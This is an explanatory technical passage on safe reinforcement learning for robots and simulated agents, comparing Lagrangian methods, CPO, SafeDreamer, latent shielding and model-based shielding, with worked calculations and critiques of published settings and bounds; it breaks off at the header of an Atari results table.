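Ray and colleagues compared these approaches in their 18 Safety Gym environments, which combine three simulated robots (a point, a wheeled car and a four-legged walker), three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two obstacle densities. The robots sensed obstacles through a simplified lidar, not a camera. Each unsafe step had a cost of 1, and the limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. The team trained three agents per method in every environment. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) is an older relative of PPO that also limits the size of each update.

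The table gives the averages relative to ordinary PPO. "Excess cost" counts only the final policy's cost above the limit, and "training cost" counts all cost during training.

| Method | Reward | Excess cost | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

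Unlike CPO, the Lagrangian agents came close to the limit. OpenAI called this surprising because it overturned an earlier result. Bias against CPO is an unlikely explanation, since Achiam co-wrote both the CPO paper and the comparison. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and suspect that the new environments were harder than those used in earlier tests.

The Lagrangian agents gained safety but lost most of their reward. With the four-legged robot, PPO with a Lagrangian earned a relative reward of 0.00, and the TRPO version earned 0.05. Both agents were safe largely because they had not learned to do the task. With the point robot, which is easy to steer, the TRPO version kept 57% of PPO's reward with almost no excess cost. The cost limit was therefore achievable, and the hard part was learning to walk and stay safe at the same time.

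### Planning inside a world model

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) observed in *SafeDreamer* that Lagrangian methods often fail when the cost limit approaches zero. The agents either exceed the limit or stop completing the task, although a robot in these environments could avoid all cost by standing still. SafeDreamer builds on DreamerV3, an agent that learns from experience inside a world model, and trains the world model to predict cost as well.

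One version of SafeDreamer plans before every action:

1. The world model turns the latest images into a latent state.
2. The planner draws 500 random sequences of 15 actions, and the model predicts the reward and cost of each.
3. If enough sequences meet the cost limit, the planner keeps the safe ones with the highest reward. Otherwise it keeps those with the lowest cost.
4. It draws new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process, six rounds in all.
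5. The agent takes the first action of a final sequence and then plans again.

The planner scales a sequence's predicted cost up to a whole episode and compares the result with the limit. One violation in 15 steps corresponds to about 67 in 1,000, far above the limit of 2 that Huang and colleagues chose. A sequence therefore passes only if the model predicts almost no cost, so at this setting the limit works much like a rule against violations within the look-ahead horizon.

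A planning horizon of fifteen steps can be too short, so another version adds a Lagrangian penalty and a critic that estimates cost beyond the horizon. Planning at run time is slow, so a third version instead uses a Lagrangian to train a policy on episodes that the world model generates.

Huang and colleagues tested agents on five tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, using images from front and rear cameras as input, with five runs per experiment and 2 million training steps. The version that trains a policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method with a world model and a Lagrangian, with 94.3% less cost, and its final cost was close to zero. With the method based on a latent safety critic, cost stopped falling at a certain level, which Huang and colleagues attribute to errors in the method's model.

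They also ran two racing tasks with image input. In the first, the cost counted steps in which a wheel skidded, and in the second it counted contact with barriers and fences.

| Task | Reward, SafeDreamer | Reward, DreamerV3 | Cost, SafeDreamer | Cost, DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | 763 | 775 | 0.04 | 580 |
| FormulaOne | 25.3 | 32.2 | 0.43 | 56.4 |

On the Car-Racing track, safety reduced the reward by less than 2%, compared with 21% in FormulaOne. These are much better trade-offs than those from 2019, although the tasks differ. In a simulator with other traffic, the car reached its destination in all ten tests, but it incurred a cost of 2.2 per episode and had trained on the same road. An agent that learned from a fixed penalty arrived 72% of the time, with a cost of 14.1.

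The planner did better among moving obstacles, where it could react to new predictions. The trained policy did better at pushing a box, which required a precise manoeuvre that random search rarely found. SafeDreamer's ability to reduce cost also depended heavily on the size of the latent state and on how well the model learned to reconstruct images. If the latent state omits a small obstacle, neither the planner nor the critic can avoid it.

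### When a good average hides bad episodes

A limit on expected cost allows rare disasters, such as the one episode in 100 that agent A in the grid world spent entirely in a red square.

One response is to limit either the probability of a high total cost or the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst episodes. Ray and colleagues mention both. For agent A, the average over the worst 1% of episodes is 500 instead of 5, so limiting it would reveal the problem. But the agent then learns about safety mainly from those few episodes, so it needs many more episodes in total.

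Another reply is state augmentation, in which the agent also observes how much of its cost budget is left. Huang and colleagues compared SafeDreamer with one such method, Sauté, which aims to satisfy the limit in almost every episode. Sauté subtracts each cost from the budget and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is exhausted. With a budget of 5, agent A would start to receive penalties at its sixth step in the red square, and 99 cost-free episodes would not offset them.

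Sauté relies on the agent to learn from the penalty. Huang and colleagues used a penalty of 0.2 per step, which an agent could in principle accept if exceeding its safety budget earned enough reward first. They also note that such methods struggle with random events and still produce violations even when the limit is zero.

Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, apply the limit separately to each of an agent's successive attempts at a new task. With a limit of 25, two attempts with expected costs of 40 and 10 would comply on average, but their method penalises the first for its excess of 15 and gives no credit for the second. It also raises the penalty according to the worst attempt. This prevents later successes from offsetting early harm, but the limit still applies only to each attempt's expected cost.

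### Learning without doing the harm first

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that standard methods for enforcing cost limits ensure safety only once training has converged. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods require the Lagrange multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the multiplier takes full effect.

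Even an agent that met the limit from the start could do a lot of harm. In Safety Gym, the point and car robots trained for 10,000 episodes (10 million steps), so a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode allows 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary model-free methods, which discard old experience, must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. They expected memory and learned models to help by letting the agent reuse each violation many times. SafeDreamer reuses experience in this way, but it still collects its first data by acting at random.

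A safe starting policy removes much of this need. Wendl and colleagues have their agent hand over to a cautious policy when its cost might exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, the agent has already accumulated a cost of 10, and its models predict a further 12. The total of 22 is within the limit. But if the models' predictions differ, the method adds to the forecast, say by 4, and the total of 26 triggers the handover.

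The agent must also learn when it can do better than the cautious policy. Wendl and colleagues train it in simulated episodes that end wherever the handover would occur. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would earn from that point, so it gains by finding safe routes that earn more. It also receives a bonus for visiting places where its models' predictions differ. As it collects data, the forecasts become less pessimistic and handovers become rarer.

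Wendl and colleagues compared this method with three others on five simulated tasks in which the cautious policy had trained under slightly wrong physics. Only this method stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five. It also met the limit when swinging up a pole on a cart from image input, but there it learned from the output of an image network already trained on a similar task. They also trained a remote-controlled race car on a real track, where it had to drive around tyres to a goal. Over five runs, the car roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy while staying within the limit.

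The theorem behind this method limits only the policy's expected cost in each episode, so a single episode can still exceed the limit. The theorem also requires well-calibrated models, but the experiments estimate uncertainty from disagreement between neural networks, and nobody has proved that this estimate is always large enough. If all the networks make the same mistake, their predictions agree and the estimate is too low.

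Vignola and colleagues apply the limit to each model's prediction separately. Suppose five models predict costs of 10, 14, 18, 22 and 30 for a policy, and the limit is 25. The average is 18.8, but the method rejects the policy because the fifth prediction is over the limit. In two simulated tasks, this kept the agent within its limit throughout training, while an agent that used only the average prediction broke the limit in both. The same difference appeared over three runs with a real race car, where the agent started from recorded drives and the cost was the energy the car lost in collisions with tyres.

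Vignola and colleagues' safety proof requires enough random models for at least one to be close to the truth. The number of models needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. The race car observed 45 variables. If a random model had a 50% chance of being close on each of them independently, the agent would need about 10¹⁴ models for a 95% chance that one was close on all. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice. Their experiment is evidence that the idea works on that car, but the proof's guarantee does not extend to the group of neural networks they used there.

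Simulation can also supply the harmful experience in advance. Moeini and colleagues train one agent on many simulated tasks, each with its own costs. The agent then adapts to a new task by taking its earlier attempts as input, without changing its network. It acts more cautiously when the user sets a smaller cost budget. In tests that included unfamiliar arrangements of goals and obstacles, it outperformed methods that imitate other learners or retrain the network on each task. Moeini and colleagues also prove that if training converges, the resulting policy meets the cost limit for the training problem. How cautious the agent is in a new environment still depends on how well its training carries over.

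All of this still requires prior knowledge, but in the form of a cautious policy, which is much easier to obtain than a model of a whole street. For a delivery robot, driving at walking pace and stopping for every obstacle might be enough to start with.

### How much depends on tuning

The Lagrangian method spares the designer from guessing a penalty, but the designer still has to guess a step size. A step size of 0.01 works when the cost exceeds the limit by 35, but the delivery robot exceeds its limit by only 0.011 collisions an hour. With that step size and excess, a multiplier that starts at zero would need about 15 million updates to reach 1,667. Changing the units of reward has a similar effect because it changes the right multiplier.

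Ray and colleagues tuned their algorithms by hand and warn that the results may not be the best each could achieve, so CPO's poor results in 2019 are weaker evidence than the gap in the table suggests. Huang and colleagues recommend trying several scales for the initial penalty weight and the three K coefficients on any new task. They capped the penalty weight at 0.1 in one version, which might be too low for a task with larger rewards. Their cost limit of 2 was also partly a tuning choice, because the learned cost model predicts a small positive cost even in safe states, and a limit of zero could make the planner reject every action sequence.

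Tuning in the real world also adds to the harm, since each setting tried needs another training run. Stooke and colleagues offer a version of their method that adjusts for the relative size of reward and cost, and they report that its performance depends less on the exact settings. Vignola and colleagues remove a different setting, the weight on the exploration bonus. Their agent maximises reward as long as its planned route will provide enough new information, and explores more only when it will not. The designer still has to decide how much information is enough.

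## How does latent shielding foresee violations with a learned model?

A shield needs a model that predicts where each action leads. In latent shielding, the agent learns this model from its own experience, so nobody has to write one by hand. He et al. (2021) introduced the method for complex environments, including those the agent sees through images. In their image-based tests, it cut violations after training by a factor of about seven. It did much less to prevent violations during training when the map kept changing, and it does not guarantee safety.

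### The recurrent state-space model

The method builds on Dreamer, an agent that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) presented in *Dream to Control*. Dreamer trains its policy on sequences generated by a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), a type of world model that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*.

The latent state of an RSSM combines a deterministic part, h, which works as a memory, with a stochastic part, z, which the model draws at random to cover what the memory leaves uncertain. If a cyclist has just disappeared behind a parked van, h can record that the cyclist was there and which way they were heading. Different draws of z can then produce some futures in which the cyclist reappears and others in which they stop.

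In the 2018 experiments, planning worked well only when the model had both a deterministic and a random part. A purely deterministic model would predict a single future for each sequence of actions, while a purely random one tends to lose information because everything it stores must pass through a new random draw at each step.

The RSSM consists of five smaller models, most of them neural networks:

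- The recurrent model, f, works out the new memory h_t from the old memory h_{t−1}, the old stochastic part z_{t−1} and the last action a_{t−1}.
- The representation model, q(z_t | h_t, o_t), estimates z from the memory and the current observation o_t.
- The transition model, p(ẑ_t | h_t), estimates z from the memory alone.
- The observation model, p(ô_t | h_t, z_t), reconstructs the image from the latent state.
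- The reward model, p(r̂_t | h_t, z_t), predicts the reward.

While acting, the agent has a camera image and can use the representation model. When it looks ahead, it has no future images, so it relies on the transition model. Training therefore pushes the transition model's estimate towards the representation model's better-informed one by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them. Suppose the representation model gives a 90% probability, based on the image, that the cyclist is still moving. The penalty is 0.37 if the transition model predicted 50%, and 0.04 if it predicted 80%.

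The KL penalty alone would favour a latent state that contains little information about the images, because such a state is easy to predict. The observation model prevents this because it can reconstruct an image only if the latent state contains enough information about it. He and colleagues also weight the KL penalty so that it mainly changes the predictions rather than the estimates they should match. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which presents the second version of Dreamer, reports that this weighting improved performance in many games.

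For their image-based test, He and colleagues used a latent state of 230 numbers, compared with the 12,288 in each image. The model predicts quickly because it can look ahead without generating images. But standard training checks only one-step predictions, while a shield chains several together. Hafner and colleagues note that a model with limited capacity can be the best at one-step predictions without being the best at longer ones.

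RSSMs are still in use. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests one in the third version of Dreamer, alongside newer designs. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents the fourth version, which instead uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and trains it in a way meant to stop errors from accumulating.

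### Adding a violation predictor

A standard RSSM predicts rewards and images but not whether a state breaks the specification. He et al. added a network that labels each latent state as safe or unsafe. This network is a learned copy of the original labelling function, which can label only states the agent has reached.

The violation predictor trains together with the rest of the world model, and its errors form the last term of the total loss:

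L_model = L_observation + L_reward + L_KL + L_violation

The new term is a weighted cross-entropy. If the network gives a state a probability q of being unsafe, the loss is −3 log q when the state is unsafe and −log(1 − q) when it is safe. The loss is therefore 6.9 for an unsafe state given a probability of 0.1, but 2.3 for a safe state given a probability of 0.9.

The factor of 3 makes the predictor more cautious. If a state has a true probability p of being unsafe, the value of q that minimises the average loss is 3p / (1 + 2p). This reaches one half at p = 0.25, so a well-trained predictor should label a state unsafe once the chance of a violation exceeds 25%, rather than 50%.

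### Checking a proposed action

Before the agent acts, the shield does the following:

1. It takes the current latent state and the action that the task policy proposes.
2. The world model predicts the next latent state. The task policy chooses an action for that predicted state, the shield adds a little random noise to it, and the model predicts the state after that. This continues until the future is H steps long.
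3. The violation predictor labels every state in the future. If any of them is unsafe, the whole future counts as unsafe.
4. The shield generates N futures in this way and calculates the share that are unsafe.
5. If the share is greater than a threshold ε, the shield replaces the action. Otherwise the agent takes it.

He and colleagues call this algorithm approximate bounded prescience shielding, after the simulator-based shield that searches through possible sequences of actions. The new shield follows the task policy, so it predicts futures that the agent is likely to produce. With 20 futures of six steps each, it needs 120 predictions per proposed action, and this number grows only in proportion to the horizon.

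Predictions can still slow an agent down. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a different predictive shield on simulated diabetes treatment. The shield increased running time from 2–11 seconds to 84–434 seconds, while a shield with simple rules took 25–34 seconds.

Simulating the task policy can also make the shield too cautious. Suppose the agent proposes a step onto a safe square, from which its policy would next step into a forbidden one. The shield rejects the first step, although it could have allowed it and blocked the second. Goodall and Belardinelli's 2026 method avoids this by simulating the proposed action and then following the backup policy, which tests whether the agent could still get to safety after that action.

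### Replacing the action and punishing the agent

When the shield rejects an action, it tries the other actions until it finds a safe one. This is simple in a grid world with five actions, but He and colleagues do not specify how the search works when the action is an acceleration that can take any value between −1 and 1.

If the search finds nothing safe, the agent takes a random action. This is a poor last resort for a car near a cliff, because a random acceleration would speed it up about half the time. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) instead trained a backup policy to minimise future cost and used it whenever the shield rejected an action.

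Latent shielding also replaces the agent's reward with a fixed negative number whenever a violation occurs or the shield intervenes. This teaches the task policy to stop proposing unsafe actions, so the shield intervenes less often. Goodall and Belardinelli explain that some correction like this is necessary because a shield may let unsafe actions through early in training, and the task policy can then get stuck proposing unsafe actions that earn a high reward. They instead give every rejected action a value of zero, which is the lowest possible value if rewards are never negative.

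When the shield raises a false alarm, the agent is penalised for a harmless action. The printed algorithm may also give the world model mismatched records, because after an intervention it stores the action that the policy proposed with the observation that followed the replacement action. The model could then learn that driving towards the cliff makes the car stop. Storing only the replacement action would correct the model but attach the punishment to the safe action, so the program should store both. The code used in the experiments may differ from the printed algorithm.

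### Why the shield starts late

A newly trained world model makes many mistakes, and a shield can prevent the agent from correcting them. For example, if the violation predictor wrongly labels a corridor unsafe, the agent may never enter it and so never correct the label. He and colleagues therefore introduce the shield gradually, on what they call a shield introduction schedule.

In the grid world, the agent trained for 10 episodes without the shield. The shield was then active in every third episode until episode 20, every second episode until episode 30, and all episodes after that. The agent thus spent about 22 of its first 30 episodes, or 11,000 steps, unprotected. The threshold ε started at 0.5 and fell during training, so at first the shield intervened only if more than half of the futures were unsafe. In the car environment, the shield started after 60 episodes, the first 50 of which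 used random actions.

He and colleagues tested the schedule over the first 100 episodes on a fixed grid, with five agents in each group. Agents with a schedule consistently earned more reward than those shielded from the start. But they did not report violations for this comparison, so we can't tell how many extra violations the unprotected episodes caused.

More recent experiments support the concern about exploration. Brorholt and colleagues found in 2026 that when a shield restricted an agent's random exploration to allowed actions, the agent stopped trying new actions after it found an acceptable route. In two of their five environments, this kept the agent from finding better routes. In some of the others, this made no significant difference to the reward because the first route was good enough. They propose starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it later, much as He and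 colleagues do with ε.

### How accurate are 20 futures?

Even with a perfect world model, the unsafe share is an estimate from a small sample. With N = 20 and ε = 0.15, the shield intervenes if at least four futures are unsafe, because three out of 20 is exactly 15% and does not exceed the threshold. If the true probability of an unsafe future is p, and the futures are independent, the probability of an intervention is

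1 − Σ C(20, k) p^k (1 − p)^{20−k}, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, 3

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 20 futures. For a true risk of 10%, the result is 13%, so the shield rejects about one in eight such actions when it should allow them all. For a true risk of 30%, twice the limit, the result is 89%, so the shield still allows about one in nine such actions.

The exact settings are uncertain, because He and colleagues give different numbers in different places. Their text has ε falling to 0.125 in the grid world, but their table of settings lists 0.15. For the car, the text gives 20 futures and the table gives 10. These differences change the error rates considerably:

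| True risk | 20 futures, ε = 0.15 | 20 futures, ε = 0.125 | 10 futures, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 8% | 9% |
| 10% | 13% | 32% | 26% |
| 20% | 59% | 79% | 62% |
| 30% | 89% | 96% | 85% |

Small error rates add up over an episode. At a constant risk of 5%, the shield with 20 futures and ε = 0.15 would intervene unnecessarily about eight times in 500 steps.

Searching for a replacement gives risky actions more chances to pass. Suppose the shield rejects an action, and each of the four alternatives has a true risk of 30%. If the shield tests each with 20 new futures, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.893⁴, or about 36%.

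A larger sample would fix most of this. Goodall and Belardinelli used 512 futures in 2023. With 512 futures and ε = 0.15, the shield would reject fewer than one in a thousand actions that carry a 10% risk. However, sampling more futures cannot correct an inaccurate world model.

### Results in Visual Grid World

In the Visual Grid World, the agent sees a 64 by 64 colour image of a grid and moves up, down, left or right, or stays still. In each 500-step episode, it earns 100 points for every black target it reaches. It loses 40 points for entering a red square, which counts as a violation, 10 for staying still, and 1 for any other step. He and colleagues used both a fixed grid and grids that a program generated.

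The experiments compared latent shielding with Dreamer without a shield, Dreamer with the simulator-based shield, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which enforces a limit on average cost. The table shows averages over five training runs, with standard deviations in brackets. Test figures are per episode, and training violations are totals.

| Grid | Agent | Test reward | Test violations | Training violations |
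|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Latent shield | 15,067 (434) | 0.30 (0.76) | 1,262 (172) |
| Fixed | No shield | 13,148 (249) | 2.25 (1.60) | 2,306 (833) |
| Fixed | Simulator-based shield | 12,468 (620) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Fixed | CPO | −2,925 (1,065) | 13.43 (19.25) | 16,455 (1,435) |
| Generated | Latent shield | 8,084 (2,221) | 4.50 (3.59) | 14,018 (1,852) |
| Generated | No shield | 6,825 (1,427) | 33.7 (16.28) | 15,309 (4,686) |
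| Generated | Simulator-based shield | 1,938 (3,552) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Generated | CPO | −1,588 (2,051) | 19.60 (13.83) | 18,705 (3,756) |

The latent shield reduced test violations by a factor of 7.5 on both kinds of grid. On the fixed grid, it also cut training violations by 45%. On generated grids, training violations fell by only 8%, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either group, so it could easily be due to chance. The agent may need to train on many grids before it can recognise danger in a new one, and it enters red squares while it learns.

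Agents with the latent shield earned more reward than those without it on both kinds of grid, but for different reasons. On the fixed grid, the rewards imply that the shielded agent reached about 154 targets per episode, compared with about 136 for the unshielded one, if neither wasted steps standing still. On generated grids, the same calculation gives 87 and 86, and nearly all of the difference in reward comes from the 29 violations that the shielded agent avoided, each of which carried a 40-point penalty.

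The simulator-based shield had no violations on either kind of grid, during or after training, so it was much safer than the latent shield. However, its agents earned less reward, especially on generated grids. A less accurate world model may be one cause, although He and colleagues do not make this connection. They gave agents with each type of shield, and an unshielded one, the same starting image and the same ten actions, then turned the predicted latent states back into images. The latent-shielded agent's predictions looked the most accurate. They suggest this may be because the agent with the simulator-based shield had never entered a red square, so its world model had no examples of what happens there. The violation loss may also have helped by training the latent-shielded agent's model to represent red squares well. He and colleagues judged accuracy by looking at the images and did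 not measure the prediction errors.

CPO did badly at the task, earning negative rewards even though it trained for twice as many steps as the latent-shielded agent. The longer training also inflated its violation totals. On generated grids, CPO had more violations in total than the latent-shielded agent but about a third fewer per training step. This lower rate was hardly a success, because CPO had learned so little of the task.

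### Results in Cliff Driver

In Cliff Driver, a car starts at rest 10 units from the edge of a cliff and has 20 steps to get as close to the edge as it can. At each step, the agent chooses an acceleration between −1 and 1, and the car cannot reverse. The reward rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the edge, and every step after a fall brings a penalty of 5. The agent observes only the car's speed and its distance from the edge.

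The controls sometimes stick and repeat the previous action. If they stick half the time, a driver who switches from accelerating to braking has a 12.5% chance that the car keeps accelerating for three more steps. If they stick a tenth of the time, the chance is 0.1%.

| Controls stick | Agent | Test reward | Test violations | Training violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Latent shield | 8.57 (2.96) | 0 (0) | 58.2 (9.60) |
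| 10% | No shield | 10.76 (3.29) | 0 (0) | 90.0 (9.10) |
| 10% | Simulator-based shield | 10.50 (3.28) | 0 (0) | 24.0 (13.02) |
| 10% | CPO | 7.56 (2.86) | 3.40 (1.91) | 973.0 (357.7) |
| 50% | Latent shield | 8.10 (4.99) | 0.18 (0.84) | 91.8 (16.85) |
| 50% | No shield | 6.63 (8.07) | 0.54 (1.53) | 157.6 (18.4) |
| 50% | Simulator-based shield | 7.10 (9.52) | 0.22 (1.18) | 80.4 (17.43) |
| 50% | CPO | 6.44 (3.00) | 0.48 (1.24) | 3,126 (2,823) |

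The latent shield prevented 35% of training violations when the controls rarely stuck and 42% when they often did, which are clearer gains than on the generated grids. When the controls rarely stuck, however, the unshielded agent also had no test violations and earned about a quarter more reward than the shielded one. CPO had more than three times as many violations per training step as the latent-shielded agent, and it trained for five times as long.

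When the controls stuck half the time, the latent-shielded agent had the best average reward and the fewest test violations. He et al. suggest that their world model represents chance events better than the simulator-based shield does. This is plausible, because finding one safe sequence of actions is weak evidence of safety if the car may not respond to every command. But 0.18 and 0.22 violations per episode are nearly equal, and the rewards varied too much for a one-point difference to be conclusive.

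The simulator-based shield examined all 1,024 possible sequences of five accelerations at each step, with four choices for each acceleration. The latent shield achieved similar test results with only 10 or 20 futures, although the simulator-based shield had fewer training violations in both versions.

### How much foresight did the tests require?

In the grid world, the shield looked only two steps ahead. A perfect shield would need only one, because an agent on a safe square can always stay there. The test therefore shows whether the shield can recognise a red square in an image and predict the result of a single move, but not whether it can detect a danger that becomes unavoidable long before the harm occurs.

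The shield also didn't need to sample, because it looked only two steps ahead. After the agent proposes an action, only five actions can follow, and movement in the grid isn't random, so the shield could have checked all five futures instead of sampling 20.

Cliff Driver tests foresight better, because a car moving too fast cannot stop in time. The latent shield predicted six steps ahead. A car that accelerates fully and then brakes fully can reach a speed of about 3.2 and still stop at the edge. Braking from that speed takes a little over three steps, so six steps leave some room for stuck controls. But Cliff Driver has no images, so neither test combines camera input with a danger that requires several steps of foresight.

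In a later paper, Goodall and Belardinelli say latent shielding has a horizon of 15 steps and still call it "fairly short-sighted". But 15 is the length of the sequences on which He and colleagues trained the task policy. In slides from 2023, He and colleagues also list short horizons as a drawback, along with compounding model errors and false alarms that hinder exploration.

Other methods share the problem. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) report in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* that an established type of shield that needs no complete model typically looks only one or a few steps ahead. Their alternative evaluates a whole multi-step manoeuvre at once.

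### What the method gives up, and what it offers in return

He and colleagues say their shield has no formal guarantee. It approximately enforces bounded safety in the learned model, but the real environment may behave differently. They leave open whether anyone can build a verifiable version or make up for the missing guarantee in another way. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes one route, in which its shields could provide provable safety with a learned model if someone first obtained a formal guarantee of the model's accuracy.

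He and colleagues also accept that training requires some violations, and suggest reducing the harm with a sequence of lessons based on human knowledge.

In their view, a learned model is still useful where nobody can write one by hand and no simulator is available while the agent runs. This advantage applies mainly after training. An agent that commits 14,018 violations before it is ready would usually have to train in a simulator, but it could then run on a robot with only its world model.

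They also argue that their shield is easier to inspect than a safety critic that has no world model. If it blocks an action, an engineer can turn the predicted futures behind the decision into images. These might show the agent entering a red square that isn't there, which would point to an error in the world model, or a harmless future that the violation predictor labelled unsafe. Because the predictor uses the latent state and not the reconstructed image, the image may leave out whatever caused the label.

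## How reliable is a safety probability computed from a learned model?

By sampling hundreds of futures from a learned model, a shield can closely estimate how often the model predicts a violation. The risk in the real environment may differ, because more samples don't correct the model's errors, and nobody can measure those errors from camera images. Goodall and Belardinelli's approximate model-based shielding, a successor to latent shielding, comes with theorems that treat sampling error and model error separately. The theorems show how accurate a model would have to be for its safety probabilities to be close to the real ones.

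### The check before each action

In 2023, Goodall and Belardinelli kept the outline of latent shielding but replaced several parts. Their world model, the third version of Dreamer, predicts a cost for each latent state, which is 0 if the state is safe and C = 10 if it violates the specification. The backup policy learns inside the world model alongside the task policy, but engineers can instead use a good backup they already have, such as braking in a car. Goodall and Belardinelli say their agents no longer need a penalty for each intervention or a schedule for introducing the shield.

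Before each action, the shield does the following:

1. It simulates 512 futures of 15 steps each, starting with the proposed action and then following the task policy.
2. For each future, it adds up the predicted costs, discounted over time, and a safety critic's estimate of the cost after the last simulated step.
3. It counts the future as safe if the total is below γ^{T−1}C, which is the discounted cost of a single violation at the end of the look-ahead horizon of T = 30 steps.
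4. It accepts the action if the safe share of futures is at least 1 − Δ + ε. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

Here Δ is the risk that the designer accepts over the horizon, and ε is an allowance for errors in the estimate.

The safety critic lets the shield account for costs beyond the 15 simulated steps without running the world model further, which would add prediction errors. Goodall and Belardinelli train two critics and use the lower of their estimates, because critics tend to overestimate costs and make the agent too cautious. But if one critic correctly predicts a high cost and the other's estimate is too low, the shield uses the low estimate.

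A critic's estimate is also an average, so it is poorly suited to classifying each simulated future as safe or unsafe. With the published discount factor of 0.997, the threshold in step 3 is about 9.17. If a simulated future ends in a state where the next step brings a violation with probability 80%, the critic's value is about 8. This is below the threshold, so the formula as printed counts that future as safe. The critic therefore helps the shield detect dangers beyond the simulated steps mainly when those dangers are almost certain.

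### Two sampling bounds

Let μ be the true probability that the agent avoids violations for the next n steps. If the shield could sample m futures from the real environment, its estimate would be within ε of μ with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent yes-or-no results can be from its expected value. The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the environment, so the bound is as good for a video game as for a small grid.

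For futures sampled from a learned model, the bound becomes

m ≥ 2 log(2/δ) / ε²

and it requires the model's error at each step to be at most ε/n in every state. The error is measured in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment give to any set of next states. The second bound needs four times as many samples because it sets aside half of ε for the model's error, so the sampling must be twice as accurate.

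The acceptance rule approves an action when its estimated safety probability is at least 1 − Δ + ε. If the estimate is within ε of the truth, the true probability is then at least 1 − Δ. In their earlier Atari paper, Goodall and Belardinelli also considered a threshold of 1 − Δ − ε. That would approve every action that meets the limit, but also some that do not, so they chose the higher, more cautious threshold.

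### Why errors add up over the horizon

Suppose the environment and the model start in the same state, and the model's error at each step is at most α. Their random outcomes can be paired so that both reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − α. The chance that they have separated is at most α after one step, 2α after two, and nα after n. Once separated, they may not return to the same state. The model's probability of a violation within n steps can therefore be wrong by up to about nα.

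Goodall and Belardinelli's 2023 proof gives a smaller limit, nα/2. It compares the average distribution of states over the n steps, but whether a future is safe depends on the whole path. The smaller limit fails, for example, in an environment with one safe state and one unsafe state, where the real chance of failure is 0.003 per step and the model predicts 0. Over 30 steps, the real risk is 1 − 0.997³⁰, or 8.6%, while the model's is 0. The difference of 0.086 is almost the full nα = 0.09 and nearly twice nα/2 = 0.045. Halving the permitted error per step to ε/(2n) repairs the theorem.

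### What 512 samples can show

The published settings are Δ = 0.1, ε = 0.09, n = 30 and m = 512. The share of safe futures must be at least 1 − 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.99, so at most 5 of the 512 may be unsafe.

With the true dynamics, the first bound gives a failure probability of 2 exp(−2 × 512 × 0.09²), or about 0.0005. With a learned model, the second bound gives 2 exp(−512 × 0.09² / 2), or about 0.25. The paper's list of settings gives 0.01 and refers to a similar bound that covers only overestimates of safety. Counting only overestimates would halve 0.25 to about 0.13, still far above 0.01. The second bound as printed would require about 1,300 samples for a failure probability of 0.01.

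In practice, the nominal 10% limit works like a limit of about 1%, with the other nine percentage points left to absorb errors. The shield accepts an action 59% of the time when the model's predicted risk is 1%, 6% of the time at 2%, and only 0.2% of the time at 3%. If the model were perfect, an action with a 10% risk would produce about 51 unsafe futures, and the chance of seeing the five or fewer required for acceptance would be practically zero.

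Suppose the model underestimates the risk by 0.003 at every step. An action whose real risk is just over 10% then appears to have a 1.5% risk, and it passes the check about 22% of the time. An error of the permitted size can therefore bring the shield close to the bound of 0.25.

All of this depends on the model being within 0.003 of the truth in every state. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption strong and suggest that it may need to hold only in states that matter for safety. During training, a world model learns to make its predicted latent state match the one it computes after receiving the next image. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that reducing the mismatch between these latent states also reduces an upper limit on the mismatch between real states, provided the latent state keeps everything relevant from past observations.

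Training reduces the average error over the data collected so far, but the theorem needs a limit on the error in every state, including dangerous ones the agent has rarely visited. Dreamer also stops penalising the mismatch once it falls below a fixed floor, so a low training loss does not prove that the error is as small as 0.003.

A direct test would be no easier. If the model has missed an event that happens with probability 0.003 in one state, engineers would need to restart the environment from that state about 1,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the event once. They would then have to repeat this for every other state. With camera images, they cannot tell whether they have returned to the same state, so no one can check the condition. Goodall and Belardinelli stress that their bounds let operators choose settings that suit their safety requirements. Operators can choose the number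 of samples and the accepted risk, but not the model's error.

### Results on Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on five Atari games and compared it with a similar Dreamer agent without a shield and another with a Lagrangian penalty. Each agent trained for 10 million steps.

| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield | Violations, Lagrangian | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
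|---|---|---|---|---|---|
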